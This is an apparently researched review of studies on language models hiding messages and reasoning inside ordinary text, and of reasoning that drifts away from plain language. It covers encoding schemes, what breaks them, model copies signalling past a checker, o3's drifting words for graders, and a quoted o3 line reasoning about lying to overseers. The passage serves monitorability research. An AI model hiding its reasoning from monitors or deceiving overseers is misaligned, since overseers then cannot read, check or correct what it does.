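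*LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (Norelli and Bronstein, 2025) describes a program that hides one text inside a different one with the same number of tokens. This is consistent with the limit because the hidden text is itself predictable English, which carries no more information per token than its cover does. When Norelli and Bronstein hid a random 128-bit string instead, the cover was 17 words of nonsense. A language model usually assigned even the plausible covers a lower probability than the hidden texts. The hidden text also largely determines what the cover says, so the cover could not be a correct solution to a problem as well.

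A model has little reason to use such a code if nobody objects to what it writes. Writing "132" openly takes one token, while hiding it takes at least four word choices, each from eight synonyms. The code is useful for concealing information, or for fitting in some extra information when something restricts the visible wording, such as a penalty on long notes.

Low capacity doesn't rule out hidden reasoning, as long as each step has only a small result to pass on. Keeping track of a ball under one of five cups, for example, takes only 2.3 bits per move. Roger and Greenblatt point out that hidden notes would let a model continue its concealed reasoning from one forward pass to the next, so its serial depth could grow with the length of the text.

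### Computing and hiding at the same time

Roger and Greenblatt gave an early demonstration of such a code at Redwood Research. They trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to answer political questions in line with the user's politics. The user's biography mentioned a birth year and an opinion of the president elected when they were a certain age, so the model first had to work out which election this was. Models trained to answer directly matched the user 54 percent of the time. Models trained on 2,000 examples in which the opening sentence stood for the election year matched 80 percent of the time. The improvement came from the code, since models that began with a random opening sentence did no better than those that answered directly.

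This code had only 18 possible messages, the model needed only one per answer, and two of the six training runs failed to learn it. Longer reasoning is much harder to hide because, at every step, the model has to read the last hidden result, compute the next one and encode it while writing sensible text about something else.

*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) separated these demands. In one condition, models were given numbers to hide in an ordinary answer. In another, they worked through a calculation in an unreadable code without disguising it. In the third, which tested encoded reasoning itself, they had to do the calculation inside an answer to an unrelated question. The calculations were simple, such as tracking a ball hidden under shuffled cups or keeping a running total and recording only its remainder after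 division by three.

With only instructions and worked examples, several models could hide numbers they were given well. Of eight models tested on the cups task, only GPT-5.5 did better with the undisguised code than with no written steps, and none did better with encoded reasoning. The models typically got the first few hidden values right but did no better than chance on the rest. Schulz and colleagues think the models worked out the early values internally and wrote them down, but did not use them for the next step.

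The researchers then trained models directly on correct examples. The table shows how many training steps each model needed to encode 95 percent of the values correctly in the remainder task, where guessing would get 33 percent right.

| Model | Hiding given numbers | Encoded reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 |
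| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Only 39% after 10,000 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Only 52% after 21,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | Only 36% after 2,000 |

Every model learned to reason in an unreadable code within 200 steps when the code didn't have to be disguised. Hiding a message also took little training. Doing both at once took 2.4 to 20 times as much training as hiding alone, when models learned it at all. No model was consistently good at it. For example, gpt-oss-120B failed on this task but learned the cups task in 1,900 steps.

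Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. Within about 100 steps, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned to hide values it was given. But after 760 steps of training on encoded reasoning, it got only 69 percent right on a task where guessing would get 50 percent.

The exception was a visible task with many arbitrary choices, in which the model had to find a good way to pack items of different weights and could try any combinations. Given only instructions and examples, GPT-5.5 tracked a hidden two-way switch through 24 changes and gave the right final position 92 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent when it answered without writing anything. The other eight models failed. After about 20 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B encoded every value correctly on a shorter version.

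The researchers changed one value partway through to check whether the successful models were using their hidden notes. After the first three or four positions, no model got back to the true sequence. Some carried the error forward, as they would if they were reading the notes, while others lost track entirely.

Schulz and colleagues suggest that the limit is how much a model can compute in a single forward pass. Choosing an arbitrary combination of items takes almost no computation, which leaves the rest of the pass for the hidden calculation. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the results. If it is right, encoded reasoning will probably be easiest in text with many unimportant choices, such as the names of variables in a program.

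These results probably overstate what models would do without help, since the researchers supplied the codes and rewarded models for using them. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* describes experiments in which some training pressures on written reasoning also led models to encode it, though they did not disguise it as text about something else.

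### What breaks a hidden message

In the earlier code, a remark about the weather that begins with a vowel means heads. If the model writes "It may rain later" and an editor changes this to "Rain is possible later", the remark means the same thing, but the hidden message changes from heads to tails. A summary might leave out the remark, and a translation would replace every word. The plain statement "The coin shows heads" would keep its meaning through editing, summary and translation.

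To measure how paraphrasing affects hidden messages, Roger and Greenblatt built several ways of hiding them, mostly with GPT-4, and had the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo reword the answers. Rewording almost always cut the hidden content to below 2 bits per answer, which they put at no more than about 3 bits per thousand characters. At that rate, a 10,000-token chain of thought could carry about 120 bits, or a dozen numbers below 1,000. Rewording hardly affected the quality of mathematical answers but lowered scores on general questions by 8 percent.

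Those models are now three years old, and paraphrase has limits that better models won't remove. Anwar and colleagues point out that any faithful rewording, by definition, preserves information carried in the meaning. A paraphraser may also be unable to determine whether a change is safe. Roger and Greenblatt give the example of two commands in a program, whose order might hold a message or might be essential for the program to work.

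Engineers can also design codes to survive editing. *Robust Steganography from Large Language Models* (2025) describes a scheme meant to withstand any paraphrase that stays close to the original meaning. Codes like these carry less information. *STEAD* (2026) compares methods that tolerate changed, added and deleted tokens, and reports their capacity in bits per thousand tokens.

The message can be lost even if nobody touches the text. In the usual engineered schemes, according to *HiTMS* (2026), sender and receiver share a secret key and use the same model, prompt, coding program and way of splitting text into tokens. A mismatch in any of these can make the message unreadable:

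- **Prompt.** The receiver has to reproduce the sender's probabilities for each token, and *Synchronized Logit Steering* (2026) notes that this fails if the two have different prompts.
- **Tokens.** The same words can often be split into tokens in more than one way. Jiang (2026), in *Optimal Single-History Tokenization Disambiguation for Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography*, proves that, for a broad class of schemes, removing this ambiguity always costs some capacity.
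- **Hardware.** Chips round their results, and the order of the additions affects the rounding. *STEALTH* (2026) reports that the same model can therefore give slightly different probabilities on different machines, which is enough to spoil the decoding.

Retraining the model also changes its probabilities, usually by much more than rounding does. Some of these weaknesses can be fixed. Jiang's method decoded all 1,800 texts in its main comparison, and *STEALTH* presents a scheme that works even when the receiver has a different model. But both methods are purpose-built programs, and a model that hides its reasoning unaided would have to do the same work in its forward passes.

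A simpler code doesn't require exact probabilities but still needs a shared convention. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same 158 texts and the same written decoding rules. Gemini-3.5-Flash recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude-Haiku-4.5 one. The rules did not fully specify how a message would appear in the text, and Gemini, which had written 153 of the texts, had filled the gap in its own way. On another set of 72 texts, explaining the missing part raised Claude's score from 5 to 57 and GPT's from 16 to 30.

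Readers can sometimes repair a damaged message by guessing. When Tailor and colleagues changed one letter of the hidden message in 58 texts, for example turning "me" into "ne", Gemini gave the original message in 44 cases and the altered one in four. It probably replaced an unlikely string with a likely word. Guessing would help little in a calculation, where 122 looks as plausible as 132.

### A model reading its own text

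When a model reads a message it hid earlier in the same chain of thought, the same weights write and read the code, the prompt is the same, and nobody rewords the text unless an overseer arranges it. The model therefore doesn't have to agree on a code with anyone. It must still be able to use what it has hidden, and most of the models that Schulz and colleagues tested with instructions alone seemed unable to do so.

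Separate copies of a model have a harder task, because they share weights but not a conversation. Shirnin and Kudelya (2026), in *For Your Eyes Only*, gave one copy two words, told it which was the target, and had it describe both. A second copy then had to pick the target from the descriptions. The copies succeeded only if the second copy picked correctly with each word as the target in turn, which would happen 25 percent of the time by guessing.

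When the first copy could write "this is the target", the seven models succeeded on 69 to 100 percent of word pairs. When it had to avoid obvious signals, and any signal that a simple checker detected counted as a failure, the range was 5 to 92 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 92 percent, and the next best model scored 64 percent. Each success conveys only one bit in two whole descriptions, and the checker did not search for subtle signals.

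Copies of a model seem better at agreeing on simple things than on a full code. *More than Independent* (2026) cites findings that two copies give the same answer in coordination games far more often than two people do, but agree less often when they have to settle on one exact hidden scheme. In *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*, models could not hide even short messages from a monitor without extra help, such as an agreed scheme.

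A code that needs no prior agreement is also less secret. If two copies of a model arrive at the same convention by default, a third copy may well arrive at it too, and an overseer with access to the model can ask it to decode the text. A secret key would prevent this, but the copies would first have to exchange one.

Larger and newer models are better at encoded reasoning, at least when the visible text makes it easy. In the packing task, Schulz and colleagues also tried rewarding only the final answer. The smaller Qwen model learned nothing, but Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has about 11 times as many parameters, was always right by step 30. It had started using the hidden notes without being rewarded for them, although the prompt had described the code. The researchers tested leading models only with instructions and examples, so nobody knows how much training would improve them.

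If encoded reasoning is hard because only so much computation fits into one forward pass, it should be easier for a model like Astra than for GPT-5.5, since Astra can solve much harder problems without writing anything. Such a model would also need hidden notes less often, because it could do more of the concealed work in its hidden states.

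## Whether training pushes written reasoning away from ordinary language

Models need a lot of training to hide reasoning inside ordinary text, but their written reasoning could become hard to read without any attempt to hide it. Outcome-based training rewards correct answers, so it doesn't penalize strange wording that still leads to one. Researchers disagree about whether this training causes models to move away from ordinary language or merely doesn't prevent it.

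### The vocabulary of o3

The strangest published reasoning comes from OpenAI's o3. Andresen's *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* quotes the phrase "synergy customizing illusions" from a study of scheming by Apollo Research and OpenAI. That study found that "overshadow" appears up to 60,000 times as often in o3's reasoning as in web text. At that ratio, a word that normally appears once in six million words would appear once in every hundred. Selective quotation can't explain a difference this large, though the published excerpts may be stranger than average.

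In o3's reasoning, the words "overshadows", "disclaim" and "illusions" sometimes appear in passages that have broken down into near-nonsense. Other words changed their meaning in sentences that still made sense. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" through part of o3's training. Early versions of the model rarely used these words. Later versions used them more often, and increasingly to refer to whoever or whatever might be monitoring or grading the model rather than to anything in the task.

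o3's reasoning showed semantic drift, in which ordinary words take on new meanings, before the model had any safety training. The researchers needed extensive manual review to find words such as "scoreboard", which looks far more normal than "disclaim disclaim". They also describe a model using "Redwood", as in Redwood Research, for almost anything to do with safety or evaluation.

What happened after o3 is less clear. Andresen writes that reasoning became progressively easier to read across GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. But *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reproduces a passage of GPT-5's reasoning that includes "But forging above" and "Ear illusions". The passage comes from an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A few excerpts aren't enough to tell how typical such phrases are of GPT-5's reasoning.

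Users have also complained about the prose of Anthropic's Claude models, and someone has built a "Claudish-to-English" translator. Sullivan and Koller give the example "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. A programmer could work this out without help, so it is closer to jargon than to a private code.

### Mixed languages

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* identifies outcome-based training as the stage that leads Chinese-English models to mix languages, as DeepSeek's R1-Zero did. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company tested its reward for words in the intended language by training a seven-billion-parameter model with and without it. Without the reward, the model mixed languages steadily more. The reward kept the language consistent and left mathematics performance about the same, but made coding performance slightly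 worse.

Other results also suggest that keeping reasoning in one language sacrifices little accuracy. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites an experiment in which rewarding only accuracy reduced a small model's language consistency to zero. Adding a reward for consistency fixed this without reducing accuracy. Xie and colleagues (2025) even found that answers to logic problems were more accurate when they didn't mix languages.

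Some of this movement is towards another human language. *Think Natively* (2025) describes a study by Park and colleagues in which, within a few hundred updates, training amplified the language imbalances left by pre-training. A model pre-trained mostly on English may therefore start reasoning in English when asked a question in Greek. The person asking may be unable to follow the reasoning, but English readers still can.

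GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, mixed languages much more than its predecessors. According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo Research found that 0.55 percent of its reasoning tokens were in non-Latin script, compared with 0.016 percent for GPT-5 and 0.012 percent for a version of GPT-5.2. The foreign words often made sense in the surrounding English sentences, as they do when bilingual people switch languages. They were more common when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops.

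A consistency reward can reduce this kind of mixing, but it can't detect changes in what words mean. "Disclaim disclaim illusions" consists entirely of English words, so it would get a perfect score, and so would a sentence that uses "scoreboard" for a hidden grader. Keeping a model in one language has only a small downside, but we can infer little from that about the downside of keeping its words to their usual meanings.

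### Six explanations

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn has proposed six explanations for strange reasoning, several of which could be true at once. The table's last column lists evidence that would favour each one.

| Explanation | Why the model writes odd text | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| A better language | The odd text helps it reason more accurately or in fewer tokens | Putting the text into plain English lowers accuracy or takes more tokens |
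| Accidental by-products | Odd words happened to occur in successful attempts, so training reinforced them | A model trained to leave them out does just as well |
| Context refresh | Nonsense puts some distance between the model and an approach that has failed | The odd text follows failed attempts, and any other filler works as well |
| Deliberate obfuscation | The model is trying to stop overseers from understanding it | The odd text is most common when the model has something to hide |
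| Natural drift | Nothing in the reward keeps words to their usual meanings | Separate training runs drift in different directions, without any gain in accuracy |
| Conflicting tendencies | Two habits that work well separately interfere with each other | The odd text appears when a prompt triggers both habits |

Strange words could plausibly be by-products of training, because training rewards whole attempts and a stray "disclaim" gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. If the word were equally common in failed attempts, the rewards and penalties would roughly cancel out, but a word that happens to follow good reasoning can persist. Meta reported something similar when training a code model. Gibberish usually lowered the reward and became rarer at first, but it could increase later, after some attempts containing it had succeeded.

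Deliberate obfuscation fits the evidence worst. In the scheming study, o3's odd words were more common in answers to science questions than in the tests for scheming, where it had more to hide. A version of o3 from late in training reasoned in plain English about deceiving its overseers: "This indicates they can't check. So we can lie".

*OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* speculates that OpenAI caused the obfuscation by penalising o3 for the content of its reasoning. A commenter notes that OpenAI had warned against this practice before o3's release, and that o3 did well in a comparison of how easily observers could detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning. At maximum reasoning effort, o3 was easier to monitor than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose reasoning is much easier to read. A monitor can miss misconduct even when the reasoning is fluent, and can catch it in reasoning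 that is hard to read if the incriminating parts are clear.

Some direct evidence supports natural drift. Sullivan and Koller report that training runs with the same starting model and data developed different linguistic habits. If training were moving models towards one best language for the task, the runs should have become more alike. But several codes could be equally useful, just as people can do mathematics equally well in English or Chinese, so this result doesn't rule out a better language.

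The evidence for context refresh is ambiguous. GPT-5.3-Codex used more foreign words when it was stuck in loops, which might mean that these words help a model escape. But the same breakdown could also cause both the loops and the foreign words. Researchers could test this by inserting foreign words into some copies of a looping text and ordinary filler into others, then comparing how often the model recovers.

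Bronson Schoen, who has seen o3's reasoning from several stages of training, attributes most of the repetition in it to safety training, when OpenAI trained the model on written examples of how to reason about its rules. The new habits may have caused the repetition by conflicting with those from earlier training, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### Whether the shorthand saves anything

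If models are developing a more efficient language, that language should use fewer tokens. DeepSeek V3.2 is a good model to check, because its developers penalised long reasoning and published the weights. When 1a3orn gave it puzzles about the order of events named after animals, its sentences got shorter as it worked. It left out verbs and the spaces after commas, and abbreviated the animals' names.

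The abbreviations saved letters but not tokens. "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, while "Dg" and "Fs" take two. "Cat" and "Bird" are one token whether abbreviated or not. One passage took 92 tokens with abbreviations, about 3 percent more than the 89 it took with the names written out.

Shortening "Fish" to "Fs" makes sense if the model is imitating people, who abbreviate to save effort when writing by hand. Pre-training data contains plenty of such hurried notes. The occasional Chinese in this reasoning also contains human errors. In one example, a model wrote 也不知到 instead of 也不知道 (roughly "also doesn't know"). The last characters are both pronounced *dào*, so a person typing by sound can easily pick the wrong one. Language models don't type by sound, so the model presumably learned the mistake from human text.

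But this is only one passage, and abbreviated names are only part of the shorthand. Leaving out small words does save tokens, since "Dog before cat" takes about half as many as "The dog is before the cat". The length penalty may therefore be producing some of the shorthand, even though the model also copies human habits that don't save tokens.

Models can also read much denser text than they usually write. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2026 study by Zhu and colleagues, who prompted models to compress text until people could no longer read it. Other models could still use it with little loss. So today's models can already use a denser code, but ordinary training has apparently not pushed them very far towards it.

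### Removing and replacing the odd text

The most direct test of whether strange text helps is to remove it. Jose (2025) did this in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, and accuracy fell considerably, according to Sullivan and Koller. Schoen adds that paraphrasing the illegible parts restored accuracy in some cases. If the model needs the content of a passage but not its wording, semantic drift explains the strange text better than a superior language does.

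This evidence is weak for two reasons. Deleting the odd text puts a model that normally writes it in an unfamiliar situation, which alone could lower its accuracy. Some of the text also may not have been typical of the model.

The writer nostalgebraist suspected that a company hosting DeepSeek-R1 for Jose's experiment had set up the model badly. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, he repeated the test with another host, using the same 100 science questions and three attempts at each. GPT-4o graded the reasoning, giving higher scores to less readable text.

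| Result for DeepSeek-R1 | Original host | Second host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Attempts scoring 7 or more | About 20% | None |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partially correct. On questions where the original reasoning was least readable, 78 percent of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48 percent of the second host's. If the gibberish had been a better language, the host that produced more of it should have given fewer wrong answers.

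Jose found this convincing and agreed that his paper does not support some of its claims. He still thinks the illegible text might help more than writing nothing, even if clear reasoning would help most. The new test can't rule this out, because nostalgebraist didn't delete any text. Jose also thinks his results for Alibaba's Qwen models may be less sensitive to the choice of host, but he isn't confident.

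A better experiment would compare odd passages with plain ones, because some plain text doesn't affect the answer either. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) cuts off a model's reasoning at successive points and measures how much its predicted answers change. It finds that rewarding correct answers is not enough to make the written reasoning affect the result. Suppose that removing 50 tokens of "disclaim" and "illusions" lowers accuracy by two points, while removing 50 ordinary tokens from the same solution lowers it by ten. The odd text would then be mostly waste, even though deleting it lowered accuracy slightly.

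### A proof that limits on drift limit reward

Sullivan and Koller also approach the problem mathematically. They measure drift by comparing the probability P that people would write a particular set of notes and answer with the probability π that the model would:

drift = average of ln(P / π)

The average is over questions and the responses people would write to them. Drift is zero if the model writes each response exactly as often as people do, and large if it almost never writes responses that people often write.

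They prove that outcome-based training allows unlimited drift, because the reward doesn't depend on the notes, and that training a model to imitate a fixed set of texts allows only limited drift. They also prove that, whatever limit a developer sets on drift, a looser limit would allow a higher reward. They conclude that developers may be unable to keep reasoning monitorable at the frontier without losing performance.

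This conclusion is much stronger than the proof supports. Suppose the right answer to a question is "yes" and people answer "yes" 90 percent of the time. A model writes the same notes as people do, but answers "no" only once in 100 attempts. Its drift is about 0.14. If it improves until it answers "no" once in a million attempts, its drift rises to about 1.06, and every further tenfold reduction in errors adds another 0.23. The drift can grow without limit while the model's notes stay just as readable.

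By this measure, a model drifts whenever it stops making common human mistakes. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but they argue that if a model wrote human-like notes and then correctly answered a problem people usually get wrong, it would have to be interpreting those notes in a new way. However, a model could instead reach the right answer by writing a correct argument in clear English that few people would have thought of. That would also count as drift, though a monitor could easily read the argument.

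Sullivan and Koller point out that the theorems also don't establish how much a model must drift to earn a useful amount of reward. In their experiments, outcome-based training caused more drift than imitation did when a task required behaviour that training could not simply draw out of the original model. If this also holds for large models, drift should be worst on the new and difficult problems that companies most want to solve.

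### The dispute over drift

In 2026, Schoen argued online with 1a3orn and nostalgebraist about what these observations mean. Schoen thinks that outcome-based training causes at least semantic drift unless developers prevent it. He doesn't claim that models are inventing an alien language from nothing, or that o3's repeated nonsense is a useful part of its reasoning. His best evidence is that o3's words for oversight changed during training and that R1-Zero's developers had to work on its readability before releasing R1.

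1a3orn thinks that most of the strange text is human shorthand, and that o3's repetition is a weakness better training would remove. He suspects that OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models partly on o3's reasoning. If so, their odd words are not independent evidence. nostalgebraist considers o3 the exception. He finds the reasoning of many other models, including some more capable ones, much closer to ordinary English. He thinks how close it stays depends on details such as the text a model learns from before reinforcement learning begins.

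Schoen's view doesn't easily explain why o3's reasoning is so much stranger than that of the other models. R1-Zero was not rewarded for readable reasoning, yet nostalgebraist finds it easier to read than even the early versions of o3. OpenAI did train o3 on examples of written reasoning during safety training, and the repetition got worse. As nostalgebraist complains, the view is also hard to test if strange reasoning counts as evidence for drift while any model's readable reasoning might be due to measures its developer hasn't disclosed.

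The other side can explain dropped verbs and typing errors as imitation of hurried notes, but imitation doesn't explain why "scoreboard" and "watchers" came to refer to graders as training went on. Calling o3 the product of a faulty training run doesn't identify the fault, and other companies could make the same mistake. People who check samples of reasoning for readability may also miss this kind of drift in meaning, since the sentences usually look fine.

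A model's readable reasoning is weak evidence about whether training pushes reasoning away from ordinary language, because companies disclose little about how they train their models. DeepSeek-AI gave R1 thousands of examples of conversational reasoning before reinforcement learning, then removed mixed languages and long paragraphs from the reasoning it used for a later training stage. If DeepSeek-AI had not published these steps, R1's reasoning might seem to have stayed readable without intervention.

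Claude is a weaker example than it once seemed of a model whose reasoning stayed clear under outcome-based training, because Anthropic trained directly on the written reasoning of earlier Claude models, and later ones learned from examples of that reasoning. Anthropic also accidentally showed graders the reasoning of several recent models. The graders had no instructions for using it, so the effect could have been small. OpenAI has reported a similar accident, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

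Schoen seems to be right that some words can change meaning under outcome-based training, since OpenAI observed this in o3 before any safety training. There is much less evidence that it happens by default, or that the resulting language is any better for reasoning. To test whether it happens by default, a developer could publish reasoning from successive stages of a long training run, along with everything that rewarded or shaped the text. Readers could then check whether words such as "verified" and "scoreboard" kept their meaning.

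## Keeping records and building on earlier work

A word that changes its meaning during training causes trouble for overseers. It can also cause trouble for the next version of the model, if that version has to read what the last one wrote. A more general argument against private codes starts from this problem:

1. Long projects outlast a single context window, which is the text a model can take in at once, and often outlast the model version that began them.
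2. Later work can build on earlier results only if someone can find, read, check and correct them.
3. Reading a private code requires its codebook.
4. The codebook for a model's own code is mostly in its weights, and retraining changes them.

If this is right, records in a private code become less useful with every update unless somebody translates them or keeps the old codebook. Over a long project, the loss could outweigh what the model gained by not using plain language. The loss depends mainly on how much an update changes the code, which researchers have begun to measure.

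### A year-long project with four model versions

Suppose a company uses a coding model for a year to build a payment system, and a new version of the model arrives every three months. In January, version 1 finds that the card network sometimes sends the same refund request twice. It adds a check that ignores the duplicate and records why.

In text, the record might be "Keep the duplicate check in payments.py. The card network can send a refund request twice (see log, 14 January)." In private shorthand, it might be "dup stays, net echo 2x, log 14/1". Or the model might save only the vectors it computed while working on the problem.

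| Version | Text | Stored vectors | Private shorthand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (April, further training of version 1) | Reads the note and leaves the check alone | Probably gets the main point but may get details wrong | Probably reads it correctly |
| 3 (July, further training of version 2) | Finds that the network can send three copies and corrects one word | Has to add a separate correction, because it can't edit one fact in the vectors | Changes "2x" to "3x", which a later reader could take to mean three checks |
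| 4 (October, trained from scratch) | Reads the note and makes the check faster without removing it | Gets little or nothing without a translator or the old weights | Has to guess from the program and the log what "echo" means |

If version 4 removes a check because it seems unnecessary, customers could be refunded twice, and no error message would point to the unread note. The example favors text in one respect, because it assumes that version 1 wrote the reason down.

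### What retraining does to stored vectors

When attention compares a query with a stored key, the score is high if the two vectors point in similar directions. For example, the key for a note about refunds might point east, and so might the query the model computes when someone asks about refunds. If both have length 1, the score is 1.

Retraining might turn both the query and key directions by 90 degrees, from east to north. The new model then finds its own notes as easily as before, but its query scores 0 against an old key that still points east. If retraining turned the directions by only 20 degrees, the score would be 0.94. That might be enough to find the right note in a short record, but in a long one some unrelated note could score 0.95. Even when the model finds the right note, its later layers may misread the old value stored with the key.

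Further training may turn these directions only slightly, because it starts from the old weights. If a model is instead trained from scratch, it starts from random weights, so there is no reason for the new directions to match the old ones.

Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026), in *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, tested four real updates by giving each new model its predecessor's KV cache. The models had to look up a value in a long list of arbitrary records. The table shows the percentages for lists of about 32,000 tokens. The last column gives the share of the new model's correct answers that became wrong when it used the old cache.

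| Update | Correct with own cache | Correct with old cache | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 | 86.5 | 90.6 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to Flash-1017 | 97.9 | 97.9 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash to Flash-0731 | 25.5 | 31.3 | 26.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B to Instruct-2507 | 55.2 | 13.0 | 78.3 |

Stored vectors can evidently survive an update, and in two cases they survived almost intact, so the argument is too strong if it assumes that every update makes old vectors unreadable. But the average can hide losses. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the old cache corrected 24 wrong answers but made 13 of the 49 right ones wrong. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) also found gains and losses in five pairs of closely related models. A project that relies on such records can't easily tell which of them have changed.

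The new errors can look normal. When Tao and colleagues asked where Thomas E. Noell's father died, the updated DeepSeek model answered "Washington" when using its own cache and "St. Louis" when using the old one. The documents associated St. Louis with Noell himself.

Looking up facts also got harder as the record grew. On a scale from 0 to 100, the difference between the model's predictions with the two caches rose from about 3 at 512 tokens to 31 at 32,000. When the model just continued ordinary prose, the difference stayed between 3 and 4, perhaps because nearby words helped it guess the next ones. Project records contain many facts that are hard to guess, such as dates and settings, so the lookup test is probably the better guide to them.

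A cache can also carry over how a model responds to instructions, along with the records. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the model before post-training, got no lookups right with its own cache because it tended to repeat the question. With a 2,000-token cache from the post-trained model, it got 91 percent right. An old cache might likewise bring back habits the developer had tried to train away.

All these models shared most of their training with the models whose caches they read. *KVShareArena* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026) also tested caches from a separate pre-training run. Every method scored lower with these caches, by as much as 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. Having the documents at all had raised scores by only 0.29 to 0.47, so the worst drop was about as large as the whole benefit.

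These experiments test an easier case than version 4's in the example, because the caches came from readable documents. If a cache fails, a program can run the new model on the original text. When a model has reasoned in vectors from the start, there is no original text.

### Latent memory and text notes

Latent memory consists of vectors that an agent keeps for later use. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) says that latent memory may preserve fine detail that text loses, adds little delay and avoids storing information in readable form. *ElasticMem* (2026) describes text memories as interpretable but says they use many tokens. The privacy advantage of latent memory is doubtful, since Shi and colleagues warn that a cache may reveal its text to anyone who can read or probe it.

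Latent memory can help an agent within one project. *Memorilla* (2026) stores encoded documents and turns them into a few vectors suited to the current question. In text-based adventure games, an agent with this memory finished 37.5 percent of new games in at least one of three attempts, compared with 25 percent when the same agent had its full history in its context. The gain came partly because the agent escaped loops in which it kept walking the same route. But a full history is a weak form of text memory, because the agent has to find what matters in it at every turn, and good notes might have closed some of the gap. The comparison also did not involve a change of model.

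Text notes also have problems. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, gave two small models, Llama and Qwen, 48 invented project histories with 160 questions each. Each model wrote notes on every history, then answered questions from its own notes and from the other model's. Llama got 37.6 percent right from its own notes and 47.5 percent from Qwen's. Qwen got 47.2 percent right from its own notes and 33.9 percent from Llama's.

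Both models did better with Qwen's notes, so a private style was not the main problem. Llama's notes left out more: in an earlier trial they preserved 64.5 percent of the necessary evidence, while Qwen's preserved 85.6 percent. Goyal and Ray traced about 80 percent of the lost accuracy to the note-writing step, and partly rewriting the notes in the reader's style did not help.

Such losses could build up. If each of four versions rewrote its predecessor's notes and kept 85.6 percent of what mattered, only 54 percent would remain after the fourth. Later rewrites might lose less, because the notes would already be short, but they could not restore a missing fact. When Goyal and Ray had models repair old notes without the original history, none of the repairs reached 90 percent of the accuracy of fresh notes. With the original history, Qwen reached that level in 34 of 48 cases, at a typical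 cost of 76 cents. Llama never did, because it kept hitting its limit on output length.

Two kinds of text record did much better. Llama answered 71 percent of questions correctly from the full transcript, and Qwen 91 percent. When the models filled in records with a fixed format, such as "project A, deadline, Friday", Llama got about 85 percent right and Qwen 99 percent, and which model had written the records made almost no difference. The researchers had designed the format around the facts in these histories, so a real project with less predictable facts would probably benefit less.

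*MIGRO* (2026) describes a system that stores the exact words of past conversations and uses approximate vectors only to find them. It also gives a short proof of why summaries are risky. If two different histories produce the same stored memory, no later model, however capable, can use that memory to reliably answer a question on which the histories differ. For example, if a project's budget was first 17 and later 19, and the memory holds only the 19, no model can recover the 17 from it.

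In one test, a Qwen model with four billion parameters built the memory, and three larger Qwen models inherited it in turn. Scores on questions about the conversations rose from 54.1 to 55.5, 60.4 and 62.3. When the larger models each built their own memory from the full history, they scored 55.7, 60.3 and 61.8. The inherited memory therefore worked about as well as a new one, and better models got more out of it. Another system in the comparison, LSTMem, scored 10.7 when it answered only from its stored state and 40.6, in a separate run, when it could use the retained history.

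An agent can also store what it learns in its weights by training as it works. A commenter on *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* compares this to neuralese because any written account of what the agent learned may be inaccurate. What the agent learns this way doesn't carry over when the developer moves to a model trained from scratch.

### What text makes possible

With text records, version 4 in the example can search for "payments.py" and find every note that mentions it. It can compare the January and July versions of a note line by line, see that "twice" became "three times", and look for the reason. Vectors allow search by meaning, which finds relevant notes that use other words, but a reader still has to be able to check the content of the notes found.

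Text also lets a reader correct one fact without changing the rest. In a KV cache, the vectors for each token depend on all the text before it. After a correction near the beginning, a program has to recompute everything that follows, or later vectors may still reflect the error. Citations are also easier to check in text. A stored vector can point to a log file, but without the codebook nobody can confirm that the file supports the claim the vector encodes.

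A developer can also train any later model on old text, even if the new model has a different number of layers or longer vectors. Another commenter on *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* suggests that a model could reread its reasoning, insert a remark such as "Ah I made a mistake", and continue from there. If the result improved, the developer would train on the edited version. The post's author replies that models reasoning in vectors might also learn to reflect on their thinking, though this could be much harder. Training on old text also passes on bad habits, which may have happened if OpenAI trained its GPT-5 models on o3's reasoning.

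Private shorthand has many of these advantages because it consists of ordinary tokens. A program can search it and compare versions, and a new model can guess at its meaning from the surrounding words. The danger is that a term can seem clear even though its meaning has changed between versions. English has a codebook too, but no single project has to maintain it because so many people and models use the language.

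### Teaching a code to new learners

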